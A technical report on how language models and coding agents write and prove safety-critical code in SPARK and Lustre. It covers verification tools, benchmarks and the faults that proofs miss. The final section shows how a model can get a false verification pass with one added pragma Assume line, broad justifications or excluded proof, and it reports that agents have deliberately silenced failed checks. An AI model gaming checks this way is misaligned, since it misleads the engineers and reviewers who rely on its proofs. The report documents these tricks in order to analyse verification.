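Whole systems usually include libraries in other languages. memcp uses a database written in C and two libraries written in Rust, and most of Aiello's effort went into the connections to them. GNATprove can't analyse the foreign code, so it believes whatever the SPARK declarations state about it. One of the agent's declarations, slightly simplified, was:

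```ada
function Changes (Db : Address) return int
  with Import, Convention => C;
```

The function returns the number of rows that the last database operation changed. An ordinary SPARK function must return the same result for the same arguments, and `Db` is only the address of the database, which stays the same. GNATprove would therefore infer that two calls return the same result even if the database changed between them, and it could use that false conclusion in other proofs. The correct declaration marks the function as volatile, meaning that its result can change between calls, and names the outside state that it reads.

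The agent had made mistakes of this kind and had ignored 148 warnings, some of which were the only sign of a problem. Aiello reduced the warnings to zero. The agent also had to learn how to mark a database connection as something the program must close, so that GNATprove can check that the program always closes it. Aiello added both lessons to AdaCore's instruction file.

AdaCore also suggests mixing languages to convert older programs. Its *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026) describes a partial translation of curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. The agent translates one file at a time and writes small C functions through which the rest of the program can call the new code. It compiles the result, runs curl's existing tests, and then uses GNATprove to remove run-time errors. Because this step can change the code, the agent runs the tests again.

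AdaCore estimates that a file of 200 to 500 lines takes 10 to 30 minutes and costs a few cents. The whole core of curl, about 150,000 lines, would take weeks of computing. But the files translated so far were mostly the easy ones, such as hash functions and a date parser, which calculate a result without using the network. AdaCore's diagram marks most of the rest as needing a redesign, because it uses network connections, pointers to functions or dynamic memory in ways that don't suit SPARK. The guide lists nine units as finished with nothing unproved, but the diagram shows one of them as not yet proved and another as only partly translated.

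The translated files also still follow C conventions. A SPARK programmer would normally give temperatures and distances separate types so that the compiler could catch code that adds them together. The agent mostly kept general-purpose numeric types, and AdaCore lets the user decide whether a second pass is worthwhile.

### Keeping the proofs working

A finished proof can stop working even if nobody changes the program. Solvers search for proofs using rules of thumb, and a new version may search in a different order and run out of time on a formula that the old one could prove. This happened to the memory-copying routines that Ochem had proved seven years earlier. An agent repaired them in about an hour.

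The repair suited an agent unusually well. The old code contained assertions showing why each step was correct, and Ochem supplied the article that described the original proof. GNATprove identified which checks now failed, and the agent could rerun it after every edit. Most of the hour was spent running the prover, which Ochem expects to be much cheaper than running the model. An agent would have much less information to work from if the proof had few assertions or depended on a mistaken contract.

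Prover time becomes more of a problem when code changes often. For memcp, AdaCore reruns the proof on every proposed change and rejects the change if any check remains unproved. A full run takes about 23 minutes on the rented server, against about two on Aiello's own computer. Aiello worried that people would start ignoring the result if they had to wait that long. The server therefore stores earlier proofs and reuses one only if the proof obligation is exactly the same. This cuts the wait to under a minute when there is nothing new to prove, and to a few minutes for most changes. Every night the server discards the stored results and proves the whole program again. The secunet collection is far larger, and a full run takes hours.

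## Can language models write Lustre?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well language models write Lustre. The only direct statement is in *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (Garoche and Pesin, 2026), which says that most language models don't seem to have enough training data to be proficient in Lustre. Garoche and Pesin are glad of this because they want their students to do the exercises themselves. They name no models and report no scores. A current frontier model can probably write a node as short as `sum`, but that is a guess too.

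Garoche and Pesin's course already has most of what a proper test of language models would need. When a student finishes an exercise, Kind 2 tries to prove that the answer gives the same outputs as a hidden reference solution for every sequence of inputs, and returns a counterexample if the outputs differ. Anyone could give a language model the same exercises. The check would be too strict where an exercise leaves some behaviour open, as Garoche and Pesin found with their students, and it can't yet handle state machines.

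In *An Empirical Study of the Code Generation of Safety-Critical Software Using LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-based models with SCADE on a nuclear shutdown algorithm and a car's cruise control. This early study did not test Lustre either, because the models wrote ordinary code. The researchers reported one hour of development time with the models, against 24 with SCADE, and just over 100 lines of code, against more than 1,000. But they gave no time for verification, and they conceded that the model-written code needed a comprehensive check, while SCADE users can verify the diagram and rely on the code generator. Models have improved enormously since then, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but the difference in verification remains.

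### Repairing contracts for AGREE

Engineers often describe an aircraft or a car as a set of connected components before anyone writes the code. AADL is a language for these descriptions, and AGREE is a tool that attaches contracts to the components. According to *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), the contracts use a syntax similar to Lustre's. AGREE translates the description and its contracts into Lustre, and a model checker then tries to prove that the components' contracts imply the contract for the whole system.

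Suppose a system receives a number from 0 to 10 and must never output more than 25. Component A guarantees an output of at most twice its input. It feeds component B, which accepts at most 20 and adds at most 5. These contracts meet the system's requirement because A sends at most 20, which B accepts, and B then outputs at most 25. If somebody changes A's guarantee to three times its input, the model checker can return a counterexample in which A receives 10 and sends 30.

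AGREE-Dog, an assistant from Collins Aerospace, uses language models to repair such faults. It gives the language model the system description, the requirements in English, the counterexample and AGREE's log. The language model explains the failure and suggests a change, the user applies it with one click, and AGREE checks the whole system again. Tahat, Amundson and colleagues planted faults in the top-level control, steering and transmission of a car described in about 400 lines (*Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle*, 2025). All 13 scenarios ended with a valid result. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.1, which are now old models.

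The scenarios all came from the same car, and even in a random sample, 13 successes out of 13 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. The result also covers only how each repair conversation ended, so it doesn't show how often the first suggestion worked. Tahat and colleagues also report that the language models invented explanations when they had too little context, and that some of the suggested repairs violated the system's requirements.

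A repair can satisfy AGREE and still be wrong. In the small example, one repair is to restore A's guarantee, and another is to let B accept 30 and the system output 35. AGREE would accept either, but the second breaks the original limit of 25. AGREE also doesn't check the code. It assumes that the contracts of the lowest-level components are true, as *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) points out, so engineers must verify those contracts with other tools. If A's code tripled its input, restoring the old guarantee would satisfy AGREE but leave the fault in place.

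AGREE-Dog's language models edited statements very similar to Lustre, which a tool then translated into Lustre. The models did not write a controller's equations.

### Circuits from specifications

Reactive synthesis comes closer to that. It takes a formal specification and constructs a system that meets it for every infinite sequence of inputs, or shows that no such system exists. The specifications use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. Tools can perform the synthesis automatically, but in the worst case the time they need grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of length n.

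*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tested language models on the 1,586 problems from the 2025 competition for such tools. The models wrote circuits in Verilog, a common hardware language. A circuit of this kind works much like a Lustre node: at each tick of a clock it computes its outputs from the inputs and from values stored at the previous tick. One problem asks for a detector that signals only when every client has reported finishing since the last signal. The paper's solution handles 27 clients. With two, it would look like this in Lustre:

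```lustre
node all_done (f1, f2: bool) returns (done: bool);
var s1, s2: bool;
let
  s1 = f1 or (false -> pre (s1 and not done));
  s2 = f2 or (false -> pre (s2 and not done));
  done = s1 and s2;
tel
```

The variables `s1` and `s2` remember which clients have finished, and both start afresh after each signal.

Some of the problems are impossible, for instance because the circuit's output would have to depend on future inputs. For these, the model had to write a circuit that acts as the environment and prevents any other circuit from meeting the specification. A model checker verified each answer and returned a counterexample if the answer was wrong. The table shows how many problems each model had solved at each stage.

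| Model | First answer | After one round of feedback | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

The competition's winner, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297 problems, and the runner-up, SemML, 1,295. GPT-5.5 solved more than either tool without counterexamples, and its final total was 92% of the problems, compared with 82% for ltlsynt. Gemini overtook the two tools only after receiving counterexamples. With two rounds of counterexamples, each model solved about 40% of the problems it had failed at first. Most of the ability came from long reasoning, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems with reasoning switched off. The comparison does not account for computing resources. The dedicated tools had an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory for each problem, while the language models ran on their makers' servers.

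Language models can also start from plain English, which the dedicated tools can't process. Gemini solved about 38 of 57 difficult problems from formal specifications and about 32 from English descriptions. The best dedicated tools solved 19 from formal specifications. The earlier *Combining LLM Code Generation with Formal Specifications and Reactive Program Synthesis* (2024) describes a method in which the language model writes the formal specification, a synthesis tool builds the program's structure from it, and the language model fills in the gaps.

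Two months before *Natural Synthesis*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) found in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* that the dedicated tools did better. They gave GPT-5 one attempt, with no feedback, at 433 problems from the same competition that were known to have solutions. It solved 229 (53%), while ltlsynt produced solutions for 396. *Natural Synthesis* reports GPT-5's result as 229 out of 1,586, which greatly understates its success rate, because Egolf and colleagues never gave it the other 1,153 problems. The *Natural Synthesis* test used a newer model, more reasoning, feedback and a different output language, so comparing the two tests doesn't show which change mattered most.

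The 53% is probably the nearest thing to a pass rate for Lustre. GPT-5 wrote those answers in SMV, the input language of a model checker, and had to give each stored variable one equation for its first value and one for its next:

```
init(s) := FALSE;
next(s) := e;
```

In Lustre this is `s = false fby e`. A current model would probably do better than GPT-5 did, provided it could write Lustre's syntax as well as SMV's. But all these problems use only true-or-false values, while real controllers also calculate with numbers such as speeds and temperatures. Neither test covered Lustre's clocks either.

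### Letting a model propose the invariants

A language model can also help to prove a Lustre program that somebody else wrote, by proposing the extra invariants that k-induction often needs. The following node is a Lustre version of a circuit from Su, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *CIll*. It adds three numbers in two different ways:

```lustre
node two_sums (a, b, c: int) returns (ok: bool);
var r1, r2, r3, r4, d1, d2: int;
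let
  r1 = 0 fby (a + b);    r2 = 0 fby c;
  r3 = 0 fby (a + c);    r4 = 0 fby b;
  d1 = 0 fby (r1 + r2);  d2 = 0 fby (r3 + r4);
  ok = (d1 = d2);
tel
```

Both `d1` and `d2` equal a + b + c from two steps earlier, so `ok` is always true. But with k = 1, the solver can start with `r1` at 1 and all the other variables at 0, which makes `d1` 1 and `d2` 0 at the next step. The invariant r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 rules out that start. Setting k = 2 would also work in a program this small, because after one step the four `r` variables all come from the same inputs, but the k needed for a whole processor can be far too large.

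CIll uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to propose such invariants. The model can inspect the circuit's source and the counterexample from the failed induction step. CIll first searches for a short run that violates the proposed invariant. If it finds none, it checks whether the invariant excludes the counterexample, and then tries to prove the property and all the invariants together.

A wrong invariant can't make a false property pass, because the tool has to prove the invariants too. While proving each statement, it may assume that all the statements held at earlier steps. This isn't circular, because if any statement were false, there would be a first step at which one failed. All of them would have held before then, and the proof has shown that no failure can follow. So a false invariant only leaves the proof unfinished, and a true but useless one wastes time.

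The argument depends on the model not changing what has to be proved. Su and colleagues did not let the model edit the circuit or the original property, or add an `assume` statement, which the tool would accept without proof. They counted any run that broke these rules as a failure.

Existing tools settled 146 of the initial 222 checks on three small processors, but none could settle the other 76 within five hours.

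| Processor | Checks left over | Proved with the model's invariants |
|---|---|---|
| NERV | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 38 | 38, one of them over the time limit |
| SERV | 33 | 0 |

The successful proofs took between 14 minutes and six hours, most of it spent on the language model's reasoning rather than on the proof tools. Eight of the PicoRV32 checks used simpler operations in place of multiplication and division, and the tool failed on all eight with the real arithmetic.

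The method failed on SERV because that processor handles numbers one bit at a time. A single instruction can take dozens of steps, and the shortest run that exposes a wrong invariant can be close to 100 steps long. The tool often couldn't find such runs, so it couldn't identify which of the model's proposals to drop. Lustre controllers with long delays would probably cause the same problem.

Otherwise the method should carry over to Lustre, because Kind 2 uses the same kinds of proof. *Invariant stream generators using automatic abstract transformers based on a decidable logic* (2012) describes how Kind, the predecessor of Kind 2, took invariants from an automatic generator. Once somebody has found the right invariants, other k-induction tools can easily rerun the proof, and *Generating Property-Directed Potential Invariants By Backward Analysis* calls this important for industry and certification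 bodies. A reviewer could then check the proof without trusting the language model or running it again.

### Too little Lustre to learn from

Language models learn a programming language mostly from examples, and few Lustre examples are public because companies rarely publish the control software of their aircraft or power plants. *Large Language Models for Verification of Reactive Programs* (2026) describes a similar shortage for CSP, a language for communicating processes, and a project to generate training examples.

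Existing Lustre code is written in several dialects. Garoche and Pesin compare six that teachers might use. In Heptagon, floating-point addition needs a dot after the plus sign, as in `2. +. 1.`, while Kind 2 uses an ordinary plus. Heptagon also has state machines, which Kind 2 lacks. Small differences like these confused their students, and a model trained on a mixture of dialects could easily mix them in its answers.

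To measure how much the output language can matter, Egolf and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same 433 problems twice, asking for answers once in SMV and once in AIGER, a low-level format that describes a circuit as rows of numbers.

| Outcome | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 229 | 150 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violated the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Model reached its output limit | 72 | 90 |
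| Model checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

Syntax errors nearly tripled in AIGER, while the number of well-formed but wrong answers hardly changed. AIGER is hard for people to write too, so unfamiliarity only partly explains the errors. But the figures suggest that a model can fail because of the notation rather than the problem itself.

One remedy is to let the model write in a more familiar language and have a program translate the result. *Synthetic Programming Elicitation and Repair* (2024) develops this approach for rare languages. For Lustre, the familiar language could be a restricted form of Python, with a few stored variables and a function that computes one step. The same paper explains that it is hard to make training data by translating existing programs into a specialised language, because an arbitrary Java program, for example, has no equivalent in CUDA, a language for graphics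 chips. Most Java programs have no equivalent in Lustre either, because they use unbounded loops and dynamic memory. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids rare languages by having a model turn English requirements into assertions for a checker of C programs. The model adds variables that record the previous state, which serve the same purpose as `pre` in Lustre.

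Grammar-constrained output ensures that the finished program parses, because the software around the model blocks every next symbol that the grammar doesn't allow. Showing the model the grammar is less reliable. In *Natural Synthesis*, Gemini had the full grammar of the competition's specification language in its prompt and three attempts at each of the 57 English descriptions. On average, about 13 descriptions still had no valid specification after the third attempt. The model also sometimes changed the meaning of a specification while correcting its syntax.

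Restricting a model's output to a Lustre grammar would prevent a misplaced semicolon or an operator from the wrong dialect. The compiler rejects the circular definitions and mismatched clocks that a grammar would miss, and its error messages can go back to the model.

The third remedy is to put notes about the language in the prompt. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GUMBO, a rarely used language for contracts on system components. Without notes, OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked for 33 minutes, took in about 19 million tokens (word fragments) and finished none of the contract tasks. The team then wrote reusable rules. One turns a requirement of the form "if this condition holds, the output shall be that value" into a contract with an `assume` and a `guarantee`.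 Another tells the agent to add a stored variable when the English says a value must not change. The team kept a rule only if the verifier accepted enough of the contracts the agent generated with it.

With the rules, the agent completed all the tasks for an infant incubator's controls, which had more than 40 contracts, using only 4.9 million input tokens. The improvement is large, but the rules came from work on the same incubator. Tahat and colleagues also demonstrated the failure with GPT-5.1 and the rules with GPT-5.2, so the newer model may explain some of the improvement.

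GUMBO contracts resemble AGREE's, so this task is fairly close to writing Lustre contracts but less like writing Lustre equations. The result also agrees with the SPARK vericoding test, where a short description helped a small model a lot. Notes may work even better for Lustre, because the core language is so small that a few pages could cover nearly all of it, including the quirks of one dialect.

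### From C to Lustre without a language model

Ordinary software can also produce Lustre by translating C. In *The CoCompiler*, Spargo, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) started from Vélus, a compiler from Lustre to C with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They rewrote its core in a language whose programs state relations between values and can run in either direction. For example, one definition of squaring gives 25 from 5 and 5 from 25. The rewritten compiler can likewise take a C program and search for the Lustre program that would compile to it.

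Their example is a C program that keeps a running total. It has a structure that holds the stored value, a function that resets it and a function that performs one step. The CoCompiler turns it into a node with two equations, shown here with a simpler variable name:

```lustre
o = m + i;
m = 0 fby o;
```

Porting the main compiler passes took one engineer just over three weeks. However, the tool can reverse only code that the compiler could have produced. Renaming a variable or reordering the functions can make it fail, and Spargo and colleagues say it can't yet handle C as people normally write it. *Modular Extraction of Lustre Models from C Code* (Correnson, Junke and Siron, 2025) describes Frama-C/Synchrone, a purpose-built tool for the same job. It extracts Lustre from the C code of nuclear control systems, whether people or untrusted code generators wrote that code.

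A language model could in principle write a controller in C, which it writes far better than Lustre, and such a tool could translate it into Lustre for Kind 2 to check. But with the CoCompiler, the model would have to imitate the output of Vélus, including its variable names, which may be no easier than learning Lustre.

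## Which mistakes does the toolchain catch, and which does it miss?

A language model's code may go through a compiler, a prover, tests and human review before anyone uses it. The table shows which of these should normally catch each kind of mistake first. It is based on the tools' rules and on cases engineers have reported, so it doesn't show how often models make each mistake.

| Mistake | In SPARK | In Lustre |
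|---|---|---|
| Syntax error or invented library call | Compiler | Compiler |
| Wrong type, or value out of range | Compiler for types, GNATprove for ranges | Compiler for types, Kind 2 for declared ranges |
| Variable without a value | GNATprove's flow analysis | Compiler; Kind 2 only warns about an undefined `pre` |
| Circular definition (causality) | Cannot arise, because statements run in order; GNATprove checks for the nearest equivalent, endless recursion | Compiler |
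| Overflow, or index outside an array | GNATprove | Scade 6 compiler for indexes; Kind 2 for overflow, if it breaks a stated property |
| Code that breaks its contract | GNATprove | Kind 2 |
| Contract that misstates the requirement | Tests against outside results, or human review | The same, though Kind 2 can detect a contract that no program could meet |
| Property that nobody stated | Tests against outside results, or human review | The same |
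| Timing leak or missed deadline | Separate measurements | Separate measurements |
| Poor design | Human review, and sometimes a failed proof | Human review |

A tool can detect mistakes up to and including a broken contract by comparing the code with the language's rules or with the contract. The source text contains nothing to check the remaining mistakes against, so the right answer has to come from outside the program, for example from a published standard, an independent program or a person.

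### Ranges, overflow and division

SPARK and Lustre differ most in how they treat careless arithmetic. In Kind 2 a type can include a condition, as in this heading from the manual of Kind 2 (2026):

```lustre
node N (x: int | x >= 0) returns (y: int | y >= 0);
```

Kind 2 treats the condition on `y` like a contract's guarantee, which it has to prove, and the condition on `x` like an assumption, which it checks only where another node calls `N`. No node calls the top node of a program, so Kind 2 doesn't check the conditions on that node's inputs. A model that makes one of them too strong therefore makes the proof easier without making the program safer.

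GNATprove also checks contracts for overflow. If a programmer tries to repair the faulty `Midpoint` by adding the precondition `L + H <= Integer'Last`, GNATprove reports that the sum in the precondition can itself overflow. It does so because contracts mean exactly what they would mean if they were evaluated at run time, according to AdaCore's *Overflow Modes*. A programmer who wants ordinary mathematical integers in a contract can use a library for them.

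Kind 2 doesn't treat overflow itself as an error. If a program converts the 16-bit value 300 to an 8-bit unsigned integer, the result is 44. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet proved that the checks in Vélus, a Lustre compiler, eliminate many kinds of faulty behaviour, but some run-time errors, such as division by zero, still need separate reasoning.

### A camera that sees to infinity

GNATprove's most instructive catch comes from the drone service that an agent translated from C++ into SPARK for AdaCore. The service calculates a sensor's footprint, the patch of ground that a camera can see. In a simplified version, the distance to the far edge is

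> height ÷ tan(angle between the horizon and the top of the camera's view)

The agent copied a fault from the C++ code into the SPARK version. The C++ code incorrectly guarded against a camera that wasn't pointing at the ground, so it could calculate a nearly infinite or even a negative width. For example, if a drone flies at 100 metres and the top of the view is 0.1 degrees below the horizon, the far edge is about 57 kilometres away. If the top of the view is one degree above the horizon, the formula gives a meaningless distance of about −5.7 kilometres.

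The compiler accepted the negative width because it was a valid floating-point number. The tests covered 98% of the service, but they couldn't find the fault either. The agent had based them partly on the C++ code, and they checked that both versions gave the same answers, so they couldn't detect a bug that both versions shared. When the answers differed, the agent usually changed the SPARK version to match some oddity of the original.

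GNATprove couldn't prove the absence of run-time errors while the fault remained, because it must show that each calculation stays within the limits of its type, and no limits suit a width that can be nearly infinite. If a program stores the width in a narrower type that excludes negative numbers, GNATprove must also prove that the result is never negative, which was false for this code. With an ordinary floating-point type, a modest negative width would not cause any proof obligation to fail.

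GNATprove left checks in the camera calculation unproved but didn't explain the fault. Aiello had to realise that some of the checks had failed because the code was wrong. The agent then helped diagnose the fault and choose defensible limits. The corrected SPARK version no longer agreed with the C++, so the comparison tests had to list those differences as expected.

Aiello notes that proofs rarely expose bugs like this when people write the code, because they tend to notice them while preparing the contracts. The agent went ahead with the faulty calculation, and the proof exposed the error only because the results were extreme. If the formula had made every footprint 10% too wide, the results would probably have stayed within any sensible limits, and GNATprove could have proved the code free of run-time errors.

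### Two bits per coefficient

GNATprove missed a fault of that quieter kind in Philipp's collection of security software. FrodoKEM, one of the post-quantum algorithms, lets two parties agree on a secret. Part of the algorithm spreads a message over a table of 64 numbers, called coefficients. The number of bits that go into each coefficient depends on the parameter set, which fixes the level of security:

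| Parameter set | Bits per coefficient | Message length |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 2 | 128 bits |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 3 | 192 bits |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 4 | 256 bits |

The agent's encoder always used two bits, even where four were needed. GNATprove still proved every obligation, because the obligations for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, and this mistake doesn't cause an overflow or a read outside an array.

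The known-answer tests for the smallest parameter set also passed, because two is the right number there. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the fault, so a project that tested just the smallest set would have missed it.

Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, and the agent had misread the standard. But the proof covered only run-time errors, so the case is also an example of a property that nobody stated. A contract requiring that decoding always recover the original message could have caught the mistake. Two bits in each of 64 coefficients can represent only 2¹²⁸ different messages, while FrodoKEM-976 has 2¹⁹². Some messages must therefore share an encoding, so GNATprove could not have proved the contract.

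### Two fields in the wrong order

A contract of that kind wouldn't have helped with Philipp's SSH software. At the start of an SSH connection, the two computers agree on a shared secret K and calculate H, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the messages they have exchanged. They then derive six values, including the encryption keys, from the formula

> HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ joins pieces of data and X is a different letter, from A to F, for each value. The agent wrote

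> HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Both versions join the same bytes and produce input of the same length, so the swapped fields caused no type error or overflow, and the data still fitted in its buffer. No contract stated the order of the fields. GNATprove had proved the collection's SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions functionally correct, but a correct hash function still gives the wrong key if the program passes it the wrong input.

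The TLS code could be checked against published test data, but the project's known-answer tests didn't cover the SSH code. The remaining check was connecting to OpenSSH, and even then the handshake appeared to succeed. The key exchange and the server's signature depend on the exchange hash H, which the agent had calculated correctly, and neither uses the derived keys. The error appeared in the first encrypted packet, when the two programs first needed matching keys.

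Testing the SSH client against OpenSSH exposed the mistake because other people had written OpenSSH. If the agent had tested the client against its own server, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without error. Philipp suggests adding Tamarin, a tool that proves security properties of protocols, but expects it to help with other faults. The swapped fields broke the standard without necessarily exposing any secrets, so a proof of secrecy could still have succeeded.

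### When no standard exists

FrodoKEM and SSH have published standards to test against. Most programs have no standard that precise, so a working older version may be the best substitute. For AdaCore's memcp, the older version was the original Python program. Aiello first gave both versions the same scripted session, and the SPARK version passed. He then ran them side by side on his daily work and found two faults.

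The first difference concerned headlines, which the Python version cut to 100 characters and the SPARK version to 100 bytes. An em dash takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a 100-character headline with two of them takes 104 bytes, and the SPARK version cut off the end. Cutting text too early doesn't cause a run-time error. Aiello judged the difference harmless and changed the comparison to ignore it.

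The second fault was serious because it would have made search results much worse without stopping the program. To search by meaning, memcp uses a component that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. The SPARK version wrongly set this component to pad every piece to a fixed length. The two versions should have produced nearly identical lists, with a similarity of 1.0, but for short pieces of text the similarity was as low as 0.31. The scripted session couldn't have exposed this fault, because it used a simple stand-in for the component.

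Contracts can leave such gaps even in small programs. *Fourteen proven cores*, the collection of small packages from an earlier section, includes a function that counts a run of characters. *Fourteen proven cores* acknowledges that the function's contract specifies when the result is zero and sets an upper limit, but doesn't require the count to be right.

### Timing leaks

A program can calculate every result correctly and still reveal a secret through the time it takes. The following function compares two 16-byte authentication tags, which show that a message came from somebody who knows the secret key:

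```ada
function Same (A, B : Tag) return Boolean
  with Post => Same'Result = (A = B)
is
begin
   for I in Tag'Range loop
      if A (I) /= B (I) then
         return False;
      end if;
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all J in Tag'First .. I => A (J) = B (J));
   end loop;
   return True;
end Same;
```

The contract is complete, since it fixes the result for every pair of tags. But the function stops at the first byte that differs. An attacker who sends a forged message with a guessed tag can measure how long the program takes to reject it. A slightly slower rejection means the first byte was right, and the attacker can move on to the second. With perfect measurements, this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while guessing the whole tag at once could take 2¹²⁸. In practice, the attacker must repeat each measurement many times.

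A safer version compares all 16 bytes, collects any differences and returns a result only at the end. GNATprove can prove both versions against the same contract, because the contract relates inputs to results and doesn't mention time. Adding time to the contract would be difficult, because a leak is a difference between two runs with different secrets and an ordinary contract describes only one run. The running time also depends on the compiler and the processor, which the proof of the source code doesn't cover.

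Philipp therefore used measurements. TIMECOP marks the secret data in memory and reports any branch or memory access that depends on it. dudect runs the compiled code many times on two groups of inputs and checks statistically whether one group takes longer. The agent could not tell whether a change had made a leak better or worse until the project turned these reports into a pass or fail result.

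The project ran these checks on AES, the elliptic-curve algorithms, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM. Philipp lists no checks for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, and doesn't say how many leaks the checks found. Passing the checks doesn't prove that the code has no timing leaks, because TIMECOP examines only the paths that a test takes, and dudect can miss a timing difference too small to stand out from the noise. Philipp therefore describes the code's timing as validated, not proved.

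### Correct code that stays unproved

GNATprove's results for FrodoKEM and SSH were sound, because everything it reported as proved was true. It missed the errors because no proof obligation covered them. A false alarm occurs when a tool rejects correct code or fails to prove it. False alarms create extra work, but they don't let faulty code through.

GNATprove labels both false alarms and real faults "mediums", as Cramer and McIntyre explain, so the two can look the same. In the drone service, the faulty footprint calculation was hidden among checks that had failed because of deeply nested loops and imprecise rules for sines. False alarms can affect safety indirectly, because people who get used to them may dismiss a real fault. Agents sometimes silence failed checks deliberately, which the next section covers.

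Some of these alarms come from poor design, such as the nested loops, but GNATprove doesn't check design in general. The agent that built the navigation software for AdaCore's simulated rover wrote the body of one package twice, in two directories, and both copies could have passed the prover. Aiello noticed the duplication and had the agent remove it, using recorded test runs to check that the rover's behaviour hadn't changed. Proof also can't establish that the interface of Philipp's messaging program is smooth or pleasant to look at.

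Two of the rover's postconditions stayed unproved, although Aiello believed they were true, so he used run-time checks instead. This is a reasonable compromise for a simulated rover, which can stop if a check fails, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

Kind 2 raises false alarms before it even starts a proof. This definition of an array sets the first element to zero and copies it to all the others:

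```lustre
A[i] = if i = 0 then 0 else A[0];
```

The definition is valid, but Kind 2 rejects it because its simple check for circular definitions doesn't account for `A[0]` always coming earlier. If the programmer writes `A[i-1]` instead of `A[0]`, the array has the same values and Kind 2 accepts the definition. According to the manual, the check may reject valid definitions but never accepts an invalid one. The input guide for Kind 2 describes a similar problem with imported nodes. Kind 2 has no access to their equations, so it assumes that every output depends on every input and may report circular dependencies that don't exist in the real system.

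Even a Kind 2 counterexample can be a false alarm when the tool uses a called node's contract instead of its equations, because the counterexample may depend on an output that the contract allows but the node never produces. If Kind 2 has already proved that the node meets its contract, it tries again with the node's equations.

### The missing percentage

Nobody has measured what share of language models' mistakes these tools catch on a representative sample of programs, and it can't be worked out from the published cases. Philipp describes a few memorable faults but doesn't count the mistakes that each check stopped. Agents fix most compiler errors and failed proofs as they work, and nobody writes about them afterwards. Published reports therefore overrepresent faults that the prover missed but were found another way, and they omit faults that went undetected.

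In a study, researchers could choose tasks at random from real requirements for controllers and other critical software. Several models would write the programs, and the researchers would save every draft, including those that don't compile. They would then run each check separately on every draft. If a draft had a syntax error, they would repair only that error before running the prover, so that it didn't hide other mistakes.

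The difficult part is counting the mistakes that every check missed. Two teams of experts could examine the same programs independently. Suppose one team finds 40 mistakes, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all mistakes, the total is about

> 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

The two teams found 46 different mistakes between them, and the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations puts the number still undiscovered at about four. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss a subtle mistake.

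The researchers would need about 385 mistakes to estimate the share to within five percentage points, and more if several came from the same program. Planting mistakes in correct programs, as Hagen and Tinelli did for Lustre, would be much less work. But the result would depend on which mistakes the researchers chose, and few would think to plant a FrodoKEM encoder that works for only one parameter set.

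The study should also record how many unproved checks were false alarms and how long people spent on them. It should run GNATprove on each program twice, once for run-time errors alone and once with full contracts. The sensor footprint example suggests that the first run would catch some serious faults, but only the second could catch the fault in the FrodoKEM encoder.

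## Can a model get a pass without correct code?

Yes, and it can take as little as one extra line. Here is the body of the faulty `Midpoint` function with such a line added:

```ada
pragma Assume (Lo <= Integer'Last - Hi);
return (Lo + Hi) / 2;
```

GNATprove now proves the function free of run-time errors, because the first line makes it assume that the sum fits. The sum can still overflow, but GNATprove remains sound, since soundness covers only what follows from the stated assumptions. GNATprove has several features like this, all with legitimate uses, and coding agents have misused at least three of them. A model can also get a false pass without these features, by writing a contract that requires nothing.

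### Accepting something unproved

Some facts a program relies on are not in its code. GCC's *Pragma Assume*, part of the manual for the GNAT Ada compiler, says `pragma Assume` is for assumptions about the outside environment, which people have to establish by other means. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* gives the example of a device that counts clock ticks. GNATprove can't rule out that the counter will eventually overflow, but the engineers may know that the device never runs long enough for the count to reach 1,000. GNATprove can use such an assumption in any later check, including ones the programmer never thought about.

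A justification is narrower. It marks a check that GNATprove couldn't prove as acceptable:

```ada
Rate := Total / Count;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive,
                 "divide by zero", "Count is at least 1 here");
```

Programmers need justifications because GNATprove raises false alarms. The last piece of text in a justification gives human reviewers the reason for it, and GNATprove doesn't check whether that reason is true.

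A justification can cover more than its author intended. One placed directly after a loop applies to the whole loop, and one placed after a subprogram's body applies to both the body and the contract. It covers every message that contains the quoted text, so a phrase as short as "might fail" could match dozens of checks. A wrong justification can also hide later faults. If the program divides by `Count` again, GNATprove reports the second division as proved, because any run in which `Count` is zero would already have failed at the first.

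Programmers can also exclude code from proof. GNATprove doesn't analyse a body marked `SPARK_Mode => Off`, so the body can use all of Ada, for example to open a network connection. GNATprove assumes that the body satisfies its contract, as it does for code in other languages. AdaCore's *Implementation Defined Annotations* describes a related annotation, `Skip_Proof`, which turns off the proof of a subprogram or a whole package.

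If the provers lack a fact, programmers can supply it as an axiom. Aiello did this for the sine in the drone service by writing a ghost subprogram without a body. AdaCore calls axioms nearly as risky as assumptions. Axioms are slightly safer because programmers can use the precondition to specify exactly when the fact applies.

### What agents did with these features

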